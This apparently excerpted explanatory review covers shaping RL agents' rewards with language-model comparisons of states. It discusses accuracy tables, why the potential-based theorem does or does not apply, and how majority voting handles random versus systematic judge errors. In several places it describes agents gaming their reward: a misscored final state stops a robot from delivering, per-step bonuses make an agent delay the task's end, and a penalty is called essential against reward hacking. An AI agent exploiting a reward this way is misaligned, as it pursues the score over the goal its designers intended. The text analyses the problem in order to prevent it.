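When 90 percent of the answers agree, the step earns 2.2 points. At 60 percent it earns 0.4, and at 50 percent it earns nothing. Lin and colleagues prove that completely inconsistent answers, as in the 50 percent case, push the two scores towards the same value. They also checked this in a grid world by making the answers about one area contradict each other. The scores in that area became uninformative, but they still rose correctly towards the goal everywhere else.

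The main tests used three grid worlds, with zero, one and two locked doors, in which the agent has to reach a goal. The researchers compared the language models' answers with the true ranking for 1,000 pairs of states. Each cell of the table gives the language model's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the score model trained on its answers.

| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
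|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.66 |
| Mixtral | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.90, 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |

The score model was usually more accurate than the answers it learned from, probably because it combines information from many similar pairs. The improvement was very small for Llama-3 8B on the task with one locked door, where its answers were barely better than guesses.

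With one question per pair, agents trained on score differences from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B learned fastest and scored highest. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no method worked once there was a locked door. Asking Mixtral each question five times helped, most of all in the world with one locked door. A further test with two locked doors used artificial rankings, made by adding random errors to the true ones. When these rankings were only 60 percent accurate, agents trained on one answer per pair got returns of about 0, while those trained on ten got nearly the best possible return.

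### Without a task reward, the scores set the goal

Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Their agents don't receive the task's own reward, so there is no separate optimum to preserve. Without discounting, the rewards over a run of T steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\sigma(s_t)-\sigma(s_{t-1})\big) = \sigma(s_T)-\sigma(s_0)$$

The scores of all states between the first and the last cancel. A wrong score in the middle of the route therefore does no lasting harm, because the agent loses points entering that state and regains them leaving it. A wrong score at the end is much more serious, because it can change the agent's goal. Suppose the language model's answers give the corridor robot's tiles scores of 0, 3 and 6 but give the door only 5, perhaps because a robot in a doorway is in people's way. Stopping on the last tile then returns 6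 and delivering returns 5, so the robot never delivers.

Applying the theorem strictly wouldn't help either. With no task reward, a shaping reward that discounts the potential correctly and scores every final state as zero gives all policies the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn. Lin and colleagues' reward can teach a task only because it leaves out γ and doesn't set the final state's score to zero.

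The sum also doesn't depend on how long the agent takes. Lin and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant for every step in nearly all their experiments, and they describe such a penalty as essential against reward hacking. Agents trained on score differences coped with a wider range of penalties than agents trained on the scores themselves. They also learned well with an ordinary discount of 0.99 in place of the penalty. This is a practical advantage, though not a guaranteed one.

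### Whether repeated questions remove errors

As with human raters, averaging reduces independent errors but not systematic ones. The errors in the artificial rankings were independent, and the score model pooled answers over thousands of pairs. Ten answers could therefore plausibly give a nearly optimal return even at 60 percent accuracy.

A real language model may make both kinds of error. For example, it might be right 75 percent of the time on three quarters of the pairs, but only 15 percent of the time on the rest, where it misunderstands the task. Its overall accuracy would also be 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 60 percent. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right.

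| Answers per pair | Independent errors | Misunderstands a quarter of the pairs | Always makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 60% |

The first two kinds of model look the same after five answers, so an early improvement, like the one from asking Mixtral five times, doesn't show that more questions would remove the remaining errors.

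The share of agreeing answers can be misleading too. On the pairs that the imaginary model understands, 75 percent of its answers agree, so a correct step earns ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 points. On the pairs it misunderstands, 85 percent agree on the wrong answer, so a wrong step earns 1.7 points, more than a correct one. This weakens the central idea of the method, since consistency is a good sign of accuracy only for a model whose errors are mostly random. Qwen 3 8B is a real example of a judge that is consistent but badly biased.

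Lin and colleagues encountered a systematic error themselves. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to move forward without falling, so they asked language models to compare its speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models' answers instead encouraged it to go faster and faster. Agents trained directly on those models' scores did better than agents trained on the differences between scores. Asking the models again would probably have produced the same preference for speed.

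Changing how a question is asked turns some systematic errors into random ones. Müller and Kudenko's vision-language model, Ovis2, preferred the second of two images in 81 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. Asking again with the images in the same order would have repeated the bias, but the researchers put the images in random order, so each image benefited about equally often. Random ordering doesn't correct a bias towards speed, which stays the same in either order. Correcting that bias takes a different question or a source that doesn't share it.

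### Follow-ups that keep the task reward

Müller and Kudenko restore the task reward, so the theorem applies again. Their system learns a potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images, applies the discount, gives final states a potential of zero, and adds the resulting shaping reward to a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They also keep the potential below 0.9, because the last step's reward is 1 minus the potential of the state before the goal and could otherwise be negative. A negative reward there wouldn't change the best policy, but it could make an agent that has only just found the goal less likely to return to it.

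The comparisons were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48 to 75 percent across seven tasks, where always choosing the same position would get 49.5 percent. The researchers also tested the usual alternative of adding the learned scores directly to the task reward. On the five tasks where the comparisons were better than chance, the potential always sped up learning, while the direct version interfered with it on three. On the two tasks where they were at chance, the potential still helped slightly. Each result is an average of only five runs, but this is the closest test of whether the form of a reward can contain a language model's errors, because both versions used the same kind of feedback.

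The guarantee is incomplete even here. The system updates its potential during training and recalculates the stored rewards each time, so the agent learns from a changing reward. Each version of the reward has the right optimal policies, but learning has not been proven to converge to one of them. Bahrpeyma therefore lists the guarantee as claimed but not verified.

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge progress in text-based worlds of household chores and school science. Seven open models picked the state with more progress in 92.5 percent of comparisons on average. These comparisons were probably easier than Lin and colleagues', because Lin and colleagues used consecutive states, while Zhao, Tang and colleagues removed near-ties from the household tasks. To turn judgements into a potential, they had a model match each state to a milestone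 in a sequence they built from the task description and one successful attempt. The models chose the right milestone 75 percent of the time on average.

The researchers added the discounted differences to a reward for completing the task, and trained three small language models as agents. Success rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all six comparisons with training on the outcome alone. But they gave up the guarantee on purpose. When adding up later rewards, they discounted them by γρ instead of γ, with ρ between 0 and 1, so the scores of intermediate states no longer cancel:

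$$\text{weight of the state } k \text{ steps ahead} = \gamma(1-\rho)(\gamma\rho)^{k-1}$$

With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the next state's potential counts for a half, the one after for a quarter, and so on. This gives the agent credit for early progress, but also lets a wrongly high score along the way attract it. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method doesn't preserve the optimal policies. The published comparison is only with an algorithm that gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it doesn't show whether giving up the guarantee was worth it.

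*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) extends *Navigating Noisy Feedback* to teams of agents. A shared reward doesn't show who contributed what, so each agent gets its own reward, computed from differences in scores based on a language model's rankings. In a rescue game, one agent has to clear rubble so that the other can reach victims. Training on the team's reward alone was prone to fail, while agents with the added rankings learned the best behaviour, even when the rankings came from the small Llama-3.1 8B. In another test, with one query per comparison, that model's answers were too noisy to train a useful policy.

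Most systems in which a language model writes reward code have no such protection. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover Eureka and Text2Reward, so a bad answer from the language model can change which policy is best. It recommends that designers either use a potential or explain why they need something more general. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a typical risk, which is that an agent given a bonus at every step may prefer to delay the end of the task. A one-time bonus for each milestone doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

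Eureka has a different safeguard, which is to discard rewards whose robots fail a test of success. No method in Bahrpeyma's survey both selects the added reward by measured performance and preserves the optimal policies exactly, but nothing in the theory rules this out. GPT-4 could write potentials instead of rewards, and the system could add each one to the yes-or-no test of success and keep the one that taught the robot fastest. A badly written potential would waste training time, but the best policy would still be the one that does best on the test.
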